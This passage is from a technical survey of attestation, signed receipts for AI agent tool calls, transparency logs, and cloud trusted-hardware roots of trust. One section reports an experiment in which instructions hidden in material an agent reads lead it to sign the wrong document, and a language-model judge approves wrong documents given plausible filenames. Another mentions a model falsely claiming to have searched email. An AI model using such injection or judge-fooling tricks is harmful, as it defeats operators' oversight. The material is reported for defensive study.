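The remedy is to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers disclose enough to do this, using the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 with usable files recorded everything a checker needs. All of them left out the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so this result is partly due to the format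 and not just to careless publishers.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one family of processors and five on another. One detail was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A difference in rounding can change the scale that the converter picks for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes. The other detail, needed for only some of the models, was the precision used for each part of the model.

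One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform tested and worsened a standard measure of text prediction by only 0.06%. Converters could therefore solve much of the problem by agreeing on that setting and publishing their recipes.

### Receipts for actions and policy decisions

Developers use receipts to record what an AI system did while it was running, which a signed release does not show. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a receipt format for decisions about an agent's tool calls. In one example, the receipt records that an agent asked to use a tool called "delete_database" and was refused under the policy because its trust level was too low. The receipt also contains the time and a hash of the policy, so a reviewer can find out which rules applied.

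The policy hash is useful only if outsiders can recompute it. Farley's method hashes each policy file separately, lists the file names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list. Joining the files before hashing would give a policy with files containing "ab" and "c" the same hash as one with files containing "a" and "bc". The issuer can then publish the files at a web address that includes the hash.

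A receipt can also include a statement from a third party, such as a fund administrator's signed confirmation that the agent had a right to use certain data. A chip could not measure that right, because it comes from an agreement between people. Farley requires the reader to get the administrator's public key from a separate source and to establish that the receipt's signer does not control it. Otherwise the signer could invent an administrator and sign on its behalf.

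The language model should not hold the receipt key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the model asks for a tool call, and the program that runs the agent makes the call and signs the receipt. If the model claims to have searched a user's email when it did not, there is no receipt to support the claim. Basu's scheme uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The receipts are good enough for an operator who wants to catch a model's mistakes, but they give an outsider no evidence against the operator.

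Attested Intelligence, a company that makes receipts for auditors, uses public-key signatures instead. *Notarized Agents* records that the company's design deliberately avoids TEEs. A proxy sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call against a policy, and forwards or blocks it. The proxy then signs a receipt that contains the policy's hash and a link to the previous receipt. A bank's auditor, for example, can check a bundle of receipts offline, and neither side needs special hardware.

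The company's documentation, which appears in Glama's *AGA-mcp-server*, describes the software as a reference implementation and advises against trying it on a computer that holds customer data. A valid bundle proves that the receipts in it are genuine and in order, but not that it includes every action. By default, the proxy creates a new signing key at every restart. An operator can supply a permanent key through the program's environment settings, but up to version 3.6.4 a tool server that the proxy started could inherit those settings. A dishonest tool server could then have used the key to forge receipts about its own calls.

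A receipt for a permitted call also doesn't prove that the call took place. Farley recommends issuing a separate receipt after the tool has responded. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proxy that issues such receipts. Maxwell tested it on 40 calls, divided equally among successes, errors, rejected requests and crashes, and the receipts correctly separated the rejected calls from those that had reached the tool. But the proxy doesn't check whether the tool's response is true, so if a tool falsely reports success, the proxy signs a receipt for a success. It also doesn't record anything the agent does through another channel, such as a command line of its own.

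### Storing a key is different from attesting to code

Moving the signing key from a settings file into an HSM prevents theft, but it does not make the key an attestation key, because an HSM measures nothing and signs whatever data an authorised program sends it. A TPM can either attest to measurements or protect a signing key. Sokolov's emulated TPM signed the values in its own registers, whereas Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, used a TPM only to protect a key.

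Sambrook and Sovio let AI agents sign documents with a key in a hardware keystore, then hid malicious instructions in the material the agents read. The keystore cannot distinguish a request the operator wanted from one an attacker planted. Sambrook and Sovio ran most tests on a software emulation of an HSM, and confirmed separately that a real TPM worked through the same interface.

In 108 trials the attacker tried to get the agent to sign the wrong document, and succeeded in 18 even though the key never left the keystore. In another 36 trials the attacker tried to steal the key, which worked eight times when the key was in an ordinary file and never when it was in the keystore. The paper's headline figure of 18.1% combines both kinds of attack, so it slightly overstates how often attackers succeeded against the keystore alone.

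No attack succeeded with further checks in front of the keystore. In the most important check, the operator registers the hash of the approved document before the agent reads anything, and a program rejects requests to sign anything else. This works only when the operator knows the document in advance. For an agent that goes through an inbox and signs whatever needs signing, Sambrook and Sovio refer each request to a human.

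A second language model was also tested as a judge of whether a request matched the operator's wishes. It approved the wrong document in all 60 trials when the attacker gave the document a plausible name, such as "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". The system's safety then depends on the human's attention, which is likely to fade after a hundred requests in a day.

### Public logs and the signer who lies

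None of these checks stops an operator from falsifying the record. The operator is authorised to use the key, so it can sign false receipts, and it can also delete inconvenient ones. In Farley's format, each receipt can include a hash of the one before, so that deleting one from the middle breaks the chain. But if the operator deletes the last few receipts, the remaining chain is still valid, and Farley notes that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. The operator could also keep two chains and show one to its customers and the other to a regulator.

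A transparency log makes both tricks much harder. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

where H is the hash function. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The checker hashes the entry to get *c*, combines the three values and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20. If anyone changes or removes an entry, the root changes.

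The log's operator could still show different roots to different people. To prevent this, outside parties called witnesses check that each new version of the log only adds to the previous one, then sign its root. If users reject roots without these signatures, the operator needs the witnesses' help to keep a second history. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version of Rekor will have witnessing built in, but the feature was not ready at launch.

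The log makes it hard for a software publisher to target one customer in secret, for example by sending them a build with the safety filter removed. If the customer's software accepts only builds that are in the log, the publisher has to record that build where everyone can see it. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes the log's purpose as preventing anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it.

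Someone still has to monitor the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that an entry is not trustworthy just because it is in the log. The security company has been improving a program that watches Rekor and alerts software maintainers when a signature appears under their name. If the maintainer released nothing that day, a thief probably made the signature. Without such monitoring, the company says, the benefits of a log are "greatly reduced".

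Monitoring works against impostors because the real owner recognises a strange entry, but it doesn't work when the owner lies. Suppose the finance chatbot's developer logs "this reply passed filter F" after every reply, without ever running the filter. The log preserves each false statement, and every proof verifies. The log only stops the developer from changing those statements later, which doesn't help a user deciding whether to buy a stock today.

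### Sello: the called service signs

*Notarized Agents* sets out Juan Figuera's Sello protocol, in which someone other than the agent or its operator holds the signing key. When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, for example, the bank signs the receipt. The agent and its operator cannot forge the bank's account of what happened because they do not have its key.

Figuera builds Sello around four properties. The service that receives the call signs the receipt. It encrypts the contents so that only the agent's owner, the person or company the agent acts for, can read them. It publishes the encrypted receipt in a transparency log with witnesses. The owner can search the log for a hash of the agent's access token, check the receipts and decrypt them without the operator's help. Figuera compared Sello with seven other receipt systems, including Attested Intelligence's, and found none with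 all four.

The service encrypts each receipt with the owner's public key. Sello puts this key inside the access token, which the token's issuer has signed, and the service checks the signature before using the key. If the agent supplied the key instead, a dishonest agent could substitute a different one and leave the owner unable to read the receipt. The receipt records the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output instead of the full text.

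Sello also has a rule for stolen service keys. A thief can write any date on a forged receipt, so the owner's software ignores that date and uses the time when the log recorded the entry. It accepts entries logged before the revocation date and rejects later ones. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation date still pass. The service can set the revocation date back to the day of the theft, but this also invalidates its own genuine receipts from that period. The rule depends on a trustworthy time from the log. The new version of Rekor no longer supplies signed timestamps, so a Sello service that uses it would need a separate timestamp service.

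The cryptography is cheap. Figuera measured it on an Apple M2 laptop, with a mock log running in the same program:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Create a receipt | 0.45 ms median; 1.5 ms at the 99th percentile |
| Check and decrypt a receipt | 0.28 ms median; 1.0 ms at the 99th percentile |
| Check 100,000 receipts in a batch | About 32 seconds |
| Size of a receipt | 467 bytes |

At these speeds, a service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use a little under half of one processor core for receipts. The figures don't include the time to send a receipt to a real log. The service could send the receipt after answering the agent, so the agent wouldn't have to wait.

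Sello's receipts may not give an owner a complete record of an agent's activity. An agent that never calls an outside service leaves no receipts, so its owner can't tell whether it was idle or busy somewhere else. Figuera suggests that chosen services could send regular heartbeat receipts, so that a missing one would be a warning, but has not built this. The log could also return only ten receipts when it holds twenty. Each of the ten would pass every check, because a proof that one receipt is in the log does not show that the search found them all. An owner who needs a complete record can download the whole log or have services submit their receipts to several logs.

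A service might also help the operator by signing a false receipt. When an action involves several services, the owner can compare their receipts, and a receipt that no other service's receipt supports is suspicious. This doesn't protect the owner if all the services collude or if only one was involved.

The most immediate problem is that services have almost no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A regulator could require receipts, and the EU's AI Act already requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. Payment companies could refuse to settle an agent's purchase without a receipt, or customers might pay more for services that issue them. A legal requirement seems most likely to work, because the service bears the cost of the receipts while the agent's owner gets most of the benefit.

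Even with full adoption, Sello would not settle the question about the finance chatbot. The developer could send each draft reply to an independent fact-checking company that signs receipts. A receipt would show that the company received the draft and called it false, and the developer could not forge it. But the developer's own code decides whether to block the reply or send it anyway, and no outside service can see that decision. The developer also owns the agent, so it alone can decrypt the receipts and choose which ones to show. Proof-of-Guardrail covers the decision to block or send, because its enclave measures the code that acts on the filter's answer.

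## The case for keys held by cloud and platform vendors

In Proof-of-Guardrail, Amazon owns the enclave and controls the key that signs its reports. That seems like a flaw to anyone who wants to avoid trusting the cloud operator, but defenders of vendor keys reply that nobody has yet managed to avoid it. Whoever houses a server can open the case, and chip makers don't promise protection against that. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks as something its confidential computing does not stop. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing too weak to stop a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises users who fear such an attack to avoid shared machines from providers they can't trust.

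Flashbots runs services for cryptocurrency traders inside confidential virtual machines. In *Mind the Gap*, it points out that a chip's attestation report identifies the processor model, the microcode and the launch state, but not the processor's location. A server in a guarded data centre and one in somebody's basement can produce equally valid reports. So anyone who relies on a TEE in the cloud already trusts some data centre operator, often without knowing which. Flashbots wants the operator to become "a named, accountable participant in the attestation chain".

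Customers have decent reasons to trust a large operator with physical control of the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of these, attach it to a running server and collect the results, and several people would probably know about it. Customers can also sue the operator if it breaks its contracts with them.

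The contract helps the customer more than the user, though, because the finance chatbot's developer has one with Amazon and the person asking about ALICE stock does not. If Amazon helped the developer fake a report, the user would have to rely on a regulator or court to act.

Some buyers reject this argument. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) surveys confidential virtual machines at the three largest clouds, starting from the usual premise that the cloud provider is untrusted. It cites gematik, the German certification body for digital health services, which requires technical barriers that stop infrastructure providers from building user profiles or accessing cryptographic keys. An operator's promise doesn't satisfy a rule like that, however good the operator's record.

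### Amazon: a single chain

AWS Nitro has the simplest design of the three. As in Proof-of-Guardrail, the verifier checks one signature and one certificate chain, which ends at Amazon. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes the same setup for ordinary rented machines, so a developer no longer needs an enclave to get a signed measurement. The Ritual engineer calls Nitro the cleanest model, partly because fewer checks leave less room for error.

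The drawback is that Amazon's hypervisor both isolates the enclave and reports on it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Nitro has no memory encryption or hardware isolation in the Intel and AMD sense, so it offers no defence against an Amazon insider with physical access. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro out of their comparison because Amazon acts as both hardware vendor and cloud provider.

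AWS also rents machines with AMD SEV-SNP, where the chain of trust ends at AMD. The signing key comes from a seed that AMD keeps for each cloud company rather than from a secret in one chip, which lets the company move workloads between its machines. AWS publishes the source of the virtual firmware, so anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash that AMD's processor reports.

But Eisoldt and colleagues found that this hash covers only the firmware, not the operating system. An AWS tool also modifies the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer can't export the result. Amazon's virtual TPM can measure the operating system, but it runs outside the virtual machine and depends on the hypervisor. A customer who chose AMD's root therefore still has to trust Amazon for most of the software that matters.

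### Microsoft: a layer above the chip

On Azure, Microsoft puts a layer of its own software, called a paravisor, inside the confidential virtual machine and underneath the customer's operating system. The paravisor runs a virtual TPM. Eisoldt and colleagues traced how this worked on AMD machines in March 2025:

1. At start-up, AMD's processor measures Microsoft's layer and signs a report. The report includes a hash that covers the virtual TPM's public key. This chain ends at AMD.
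2. The virtual TPM measures the customer's operating system and signs the result.
3. A Microsoft certification authority certifies the virtual TPM's key, which also shows that the machine is in Azure. This chain ends at Microsoft.

If the paravisor is trustworthy, AMD's signature indirectly covers the customer's operating system too. In March 2025 outsiders could not check this because the paravisor and the firmware were closed source, so they had to trust Microsoft about what code the hash in AMD's report represented. Microsoft already had an open-source version of the paravisor, OpenHCL, but Azure was not yet using it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Azure now runs OpenHCL, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and match the result to a running machine.

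The paravisor also requests AMD's report only once, at start-up, and then stores it. A verifier can't get a new nonce into that report, so any proof of freshness has to come from the virtual TPM, which is Microsoft's part of the chain.

Many customers don't check the evidence themselves. They send it to Microsoft Azure Attestation, which returns a signed verdict. The service runs in an Intel enclave and can attest to its own code, but the code is closed, so customers can only compare the measurement with a reference value from Microsoft. Customers who use another verifier no longer rely on Microsoft's verdict, but they still rely on its paravisor and firmware.

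### Google: the root depends on the machine

Google Cloud sells several kinds of confidential machine, and they do not share a root. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* is candid about which parts Google controls:

| What the customer uses | What signs the evidence | Where the chain ends |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | Google's virtual TPM | Google |
| AMD SEV-SNP, firmware at launch | AMD's Secure Processor | AMD |
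| AMD SEV-SNP, operating system | Google's virtual TPM | Google |
| Intel TDX | An Intel program inside the processor | Intel |
| Confidential Space | A verification service that issues tokens | Google or Intel, as the customer chooses |

In the first row, AMD's hardware encrypts the memory but does not attest to anything. According to Google Cloud's *Release notes*, a confidential machine with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 graphics chip became generally available in August 2026, and it uses AMD SEV. The older machine, with an Nvidia H100, uses Intel TDX. The graphics chips have their own reports either way, but a developer who moves a model from the older machine to the newer one changes the processor's root of trust from Intel to Google, and the product names don't indicate this change.

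Even on Intel's machines, Google supplies the firmware that starts first. Intel's hardware reports the firmware's hash, and Google signs a statement that the hash belongs to an official release. Google doesn't publish the source in a form that outsiders could rebuild. In *Open source OVMF binaries*, a thread on Google's community forum, a customer asks whether this means trusting Google after all. Google answers that a signed release has passed its internal controls, so customers at least aren't getting "one-offs that could be construed as a targeted attack".

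That gives assurance against a rogue employee who slips in a special build, but less against Google itself, which could sign a special build for one customer. A witnessed public log of every release would help here.

In *Transparency has value*, Dionna Glaze, who worked on this firmware at Google before moving to Apple in 2025, argues that clouds must either publish the source of their firmware or let customers bring their own firmware. Glaze doubts that builds can stay exactly reproducible, because any compiler update may change the output. A more durable method would be to run the build inside a TEE, so that an attestation links the published source to the finished program.

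Glaze also gives the operators' best argument for keeping control. In 2023 cloud operators had to restart machines with corrected firmware because of a flaw known as BlackLotus, and they did it faster than most customers could have. In exchange, a customer's machine may restart at any time on firmware that Google has signed but never announced. A customer who runs their own verifier will then see an unfamiliar hash.

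Publishing the firmware wouldn't prevent every attack. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing its hardware, and these tables can contain small programs that the operating system's kernel runs. An attack called BadAML uses such programs to read and write the machine's protected memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google sends these tables through an unmeasured channel and publishes no signed reference values for them. A customer with good firmware could therefore still receive a backdoor through the tables.

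### What Google added in 2026

Confidential Space runs a customer's packaged program and gives it a signed token to show to others, such as a bank that wants to know what code will handle its data. Google can issue the token, but Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Google's verification service only "if your trust model allows it". *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reports in July that Intel's competing service is generally available for Confidential Space. A customer who chooses Intel's service no longer needs Google to verify its own machines, though the program still runs on top of Google's firmware. NCC Group (2025), a security company that Google hired, had already reviewed Confidential Space with Intel's service.

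The same July announcement includes open-source kits for encrypting a prompt on the user's side so that only the TEE can read it. Google is also extending Intel TDX to more machine types. Customers still can't attach TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to confidential virtual machines, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*.

For the argument about custody, the most useful addition is a check on where a machine is. Until recently, an Intel report from Google Cloud contained no evidence that Google owned the hardware. Anyone could download Google's firmware, start it on an Intel server at home and obtain a report that looked the same. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two new checks:

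- Intel's certificate for each machine's key contains an identifier for the platform. The verifier looks this up in a public registry that Google maintains. If the machine is there, the registry gives its location and the date when Google last renewed its attestation certificates.
- Google puts a hash of the customer's project number, zone and machine number into a field of the report. This stops a developer from presenting a report from some other customer's machine as its own.

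The second check adds little security without the first, because whoever runs the host chooses what goes into that field. The first is stronger because Intel's signature fixes the identifier in the certificate. If someone extracts the key from a server in a basement and forges a report, the verifier rejects it because the registry has no entry for that identifier. But the registry does not protect against a Google employee who extracts a key from a machine in Google's own building.

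Flashbots has already added the registry check to its verification software. It would have preferred an Intel scheme that any hosting company could join, but Google's scheme was available.

### Secret legal demands

Even an operator with guards and a reputation to protect may have to obey a court or an intelligence agency, and may have to do so secretly. The Ritual engineer gives the example of national security letters, which are US government demands for records that usually come with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The post overstates their reach when it suggests that someone holding such a letter would get "everything" from the cloud provider's lawyers. A letter to a communications company covers subscriber and billing records, and the government needs a warrant or another kind of order to get the contents. The concern still holds, because those orders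 can also be secret.

Confidential computing makes it harder for a cloud operator to obey an order to hand over data. With an ordinary server, a few people can copy the disk and memory in an afternoon. With a confidential virtual machine, the operator first has to attack its own product, for instance by signing altered firmware or tapping the hardware. In the United States, it may have grounds to refuse. *Compute Monitoring*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that forcing providers to write decryption tools is probably compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

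Glaze thinks the purpose of confidential computing (CC) is to create this extra work. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes a passage in which Glaze writes that "CC is for making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive" and calls it a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties, since no security layer has ever been perfect. A company that ordered its staff to steal from customers could lose its business if any one of them revealed it.

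This modest claim holds better for some attacks than for others. Tapping memory in a guarded building takes several people, any of whom might talk, whereas altering the firmware or the hardware tables might take only one engineer with the right access. A compelled operator also has less to overcome where its own software signs the measurements, as with Nitro or AMD SEV on Google Cloud. And the argument depends on whistleblowers being able to reach a newspaper and customers being able to leave, so it may not hold for data centres in other countries.

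Governments that issue secret orders to vendors usually want data. An investigator might well want to read what someone told a chatbot, but would seldom need the vendor to state falsely that a particular filter had checked the reply. The risk of secret orders is therefore a serious objection to relying on a vendor's key to guarantee privacy, but a weaker objection to using it as evidence that a safety policy ran.

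### Private AI services

Several companies have built AI services on the promise that even they can't read a user's prompts. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes their common pattern. The user's app checks an attestation from the server, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The company publishes a log of its releases or some of its code so that outsiders can interpret a measurement. Four of the five services below were in production by June 2026, and the fifth, Anthropic's, was a published design.

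| Service | Where the chain ends | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Images of each production release, with a public log; source code for some parts |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google for its TPUs, AMD for ordinary processors | Some of the attestation code; most of the server's code is closed |
| Meta's Private Processing, for WhatsApp | AMD and Nvidia | Hashes of releases in an outside log; images and some source code for researchers |
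| Anthropic's trusted virtual machine | The server's hardware root, with Anthropic signing the code allowed to run | The design only |
| Tinfoil | AMD or Intel, and Nvidia | The source code of what runs in the TEE, with public build records |

The case for trusting whoever has custody of the hardware is weaker for Meta's Private Processing than for Proof-of-Guardrail. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the developer has a motive to cheat, but Amazon holds the machine. Meta runs Private Processing in its own data centres, so the company that users want to keep out has physical access. AMD's signature still limits what Meta can do in software, but Meta's physical security does not protect users from Meta itself.

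Apple goes furthest, because it designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the service. To address the objection that one company controls every part, Apple opens its software to inspection. A user's device refuses to send a request to any server whose software measurement isn't in a public log, so Apple couldn't target one person with a special build without publishing it. Researchers can download the logged images and inspect them.

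That protects against a dishonest release but not against a vendor that misuses its root key. Gloria Z observes of hardware vendors in general that anyone who can certify a hardware key can produce a valid report for any measurement without having the chip. Apple could in principle certify a key held on an ordinary server, have that server report the hash of a logged release, and run something else while the log looked normal. Apple says that an outside observer monitors its certification of each server, which is where a false certificate would have to start, but the user still has to trust that the observer saw every certificate.

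## The case for combining roots, sharing one key among many, or replacing keys with proofs

Any design that relies on a single root fails if somebody misuses that root's key, whether it belongs to Apple, AMD or Amazon. A verifier can reduce the risk by requiring signatures from two parties, so that an attacker has to defeat both. A group can also divide one key among its members, so that no member can use it alone. For some policies, a developer could instead prove mathematically that an action met the policy, which needs no attestation key.

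### Adding the cloud operator's signature to Intel's

An Intel attestation report doesn't show where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a protocol that also requires a signature from a TPM that the cloud operator has certified. Most of the team works at Flashbots.

Collecting the two signatures separately would not be enough. The developer could run the confidential virtual machine at home and forward the TPM request to an honest server at Google. Both signatures would be genuine, but they would come from different machines. DCEA therefore ties them together. In its stronger version, a customer rents a whole physical server and installs the hypervisor on it:

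1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) measures the hypervisor and the program that provides virtual TPMs. It records the results in two registers of the server's physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key and seals it to those registers, so the key works only while they hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new public key. The cloud operator has certified the physical TPM, so this signature links the new key to the operator.
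3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key into its Intel attestation report.
4. The verifier sends a fresh nonce and receives the Intel report and the virtual TPM's report. It checks that both contain the nonce, that both certificate chains are valid, that the hash matches the TPM's key, and that the two reports agree on which software the virtual machine loaded.

If the customer installs an altered hypervisor, the registers change and the key stops working. This check adds to Intel's report, which doesn't cover the hypervisor, even though the hypervisor can spy on a virtual machine through side channels such as the timing of its memory accesses.

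In the weaker version, the customer rents an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The cloud operator runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM and issues the certificates, so the second signature is only as trustworthy as the operator's procedures.

Rezabek and colleagues prove that both signatures must come from the same server if the attacker controls only software and can't forge a chip's signature. The proof therefore doesn't cover stolen chip keys, which are one of the main reasons to want to know where a server is. An attacker who has extracted the key from an Intel chip at home could request a fresh TPM report from an honest server at Google, then forge an Intel report containing the matching hash. To catch this, the verifier would also have to look up the machine in Google's registry.

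The check takes about 0.6 seconds on an ordinary Google virtual machine, with 0.3 for the virtual TPM's signature, 0.05 for Intel's report and 0.2 for the comparison. The stronger version, which uses a physical TPM, is slower. The TPM took 0.55 seconds to sign and Intel's report took 1.1 seconds on the team's own server, so the steps would take nearly two seconds if run one after another. A chatbot could run the check once per conversation instead of once per reply.

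DCEA is still a prototype, and only Google offered the hardware for both versions of it among the five clouds that Rezabek and colleagues compared. DCEA doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that Intel provides for measuring software after launch. Flashbots adds that cloud operators may not want to give customers access to physical TPMs, because doing so complicates their operations and can expose details of their systems.

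### An owner's signature on the machine's identity

Intel has a simpler scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), in which the cloud operator signs a statement that it owns a particular machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft for the IETF, defines the format.

Each Intel processor has a permanent identifier. The machine also generates a platform identity when it first starts, and Intel signs a document linking the two. The operator looks the machine up in an inventory of its processors' permanent identifiers and signs an endorsement linking the platform identity to its owner, such as Microsoft. The chip automatically includes the platform identity in its attestation data. A verifier compares that identity with the one in the endorsement to learn who owns the machine.

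The platform identity stays the same through firmware updates, so the operator doesn't have to sign a new endorsement after every patch. A factory reset replaces the identity. If an operator resets an old server before selling it, the existing endorsement will no longer match.

A thief wouldn't reset the server, and Flashbots points out that a stolen machine keeps its identity when it restarts, so it can go on producing attestations that seem to come from the cloud. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Each one must have an expiry date, but the default in Intel's software is five years, so a stolen server could pass as Microsoft's for up to that long. The operator could revoke the certificate that signed the endorsement, but this would invalidate every other endorsement under it. Bronk and colleagues suggest using separate certificates for different fleets or batches to limit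 the damage.

The verifier also has to decide whose endorsements to accept. The company that signs an endorsement may not be the owner it names, because an operator may delegate the signing. A verifier that checked only the owner's name could therefore accept anyone's claim that a server belongs to Microsoft.

POE was not ready for general use in 2026. The July draft lists no implementations. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announces the first release of Intel's tool, which extracts the identifiers that an endorsement needs but leaves the signing for later. Operators also have a reason to wait. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel plans to put endorsements inside the attestation report, and operators would then have to scrap any system they had built to distribute them separately.

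Google's public registry of its Intel machines already answers the same question for Google's cloud:

| Scheme | What a successful check shows | What it leaves out | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | The virtual machine is on the same server as a TPM that the operator certified, under an approved hypervisor | Physical attacks by the operator | Prototype |
| POE | The named owner was responsible for this machine when it signed | The hypervisor, and whether the machine has since left the building | Draft standard with early tools |
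| Google's registry | Google lists this machine as its own | The hypervisor, and physical attacks by Google | Available, for Google's machines only |

Some hosting companies can't or won't sign anything. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. The witnesses act as another root of trust that doesn't depend on the provider's key. But someone has to verify every processor individually, and the alliance's public register can't yet be searched.

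### How much extra roots help

The operator's signature is evidence of where the finance chatbot's server is, but Intel's key is still the only evidence that the server loaded the filter. To get independent evidence of that, the developer would have to run the filter again under a different root. It could send each draft reply to three copies of the filter, on machines whose reports are verified with root keys from Intel, AMD and Amazon respectively. The user's software would accept the reply only if at least two valid reports showed that it had passed.

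Suppose each root has a 0.05 chance of failing during the year, where failing means that an attacker can forge its reports. The number is only for illustration. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three fail is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The first term covers the three ways exactly two roots can fail, and the second covers the case where all three fail. An attacker's chance of success drops from one in 20 to about one in 138.

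Now add a 0.03 chance of a flaw that defeats all three roots together. They might share a vulnerable component, or one attack might work on several makers' chips, as some attacks on memory work on both Intel's and AMD's. The chance of a forgery becomes

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.037

The shared flaw accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining risk. Requiring all three signatures would hardly help, and the service would then stop whenever one root was unavailable:

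| Rule | Chance of defeat, independent failures only | Chance of defeat, with a 0.03 shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One root | 0.05 | 0.079 |
| Two of three roots | 0.00725 | 0.037 |
| All three roots | 0.000125 | 0.030 |
| Three keys in a chain | 0.143 | 0.168 |

The bottom row describes a chain, in which each key vouches for the next. For example, a chip might certify a virtual TPM's key, which might then certify an application's key. This can look as thorough as using independent roots because the user sees three valid signatures, but an attacker who steals any one key can forge everything below it, including the statement the user relies on. The chance of defeat is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143, nearly three times that of a single root. With independent roots, each signer has to reach the same conclusion from its own evidence.

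DCEA falls between. The verifier requires both signatures, and Intel doesn't issue the operator's certificate. But Intel makes both the confidential virtual machine's protection and the TXT feature that measures the hypervisor, so a flaw in an Intel processor might undermine both halves of the evidence. Using roots from different makers reduces this overlap, and open chip designs might eventually reduce it further.

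Adding roots can also make data harder to keep secret. The Ritual engineer observes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that adding operators strengthens integrity, because one honest operator can expose a false result, but weakens confidentiality, because every operator that holds the data can leak it. With the numbers above, sending the user's question to all three machines reduces the chance of a forged result to 0.00725 but raises the chance of a leak from 0.05 to 0.143. That is a good trade for a public filter checking a reply that contains nothing private, but a bad one for a user who has just told the chatbot about their debts.

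### A shared software key above the chips

Another response to fallible chips is to put a replaceable key above them. Phala, a confidential cloud computing company, argues for this in its documentation for dstack, the software its cloud runs on. Phala says that an attacker who extracts a chip's root secret can imitate the chip in software, so the chip maker's updates no longer help. It adds that an application that gets its keys from one chip loses its data and identity if that chip fails.

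In Phala's design, applications instead get their keys from a key service. Like the key broker for encrypted model weights, the service releases keys only after accepting an attestation. An application receives the same keys on any accepted machine, so it can move from one maker's hardware to another's.

If researchers break a line of chips, the service can refuse all attestations from that line. It can also recheck machines periodically, move applications off suspect machines and give those applications new keys. Users rely on the same root throughout. With a plain hardware root, every verifier would have to learn separately to reject the broken chips.

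Phala proposes dividing the root secret among many nodes, so that no one has to trust a single company to run the key service. A simple way to divide a secret uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Three nodes receive one value each, 10 at *x* = 1, 13 at *x* = 2 and 16 at *x* = 3. Any two nodes can together work out the line and find the secret at *x* = 0, but one node can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Curves with more bends require more nodes. In practice, the nodes use secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate with their shares without assembling the secret in one place.

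According to Phala, an attacker typically has to control two-thirds of the nodes to get the secret, and the service survives if up to a third of them fail. With nine nodes, six can use the secret together, so three can go offline without stopping the service. The nodes run in TEEs and must attest to their code. A smart contract, a program that runs publicly on a blockchain, determines which code and hardware to admit. Node operators may also have to deposit money that they lose if they misbehave.

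Dividing the secret among nodes limits what an attacker gains from one forged attestation. In 2025 researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs, and received the seed from which the network derives its keys. In Phala's design, the same forgery would have given them only one share. But if an attestation were the only requirement for joining, they could have repeated the forgery until they controlled two-thirds of the nodes. The threshold protects the secret only if something other than the chip's signature shows that the nodes belong to different people. Deposits alone don't show this, because a rich attacker can pay several of them.

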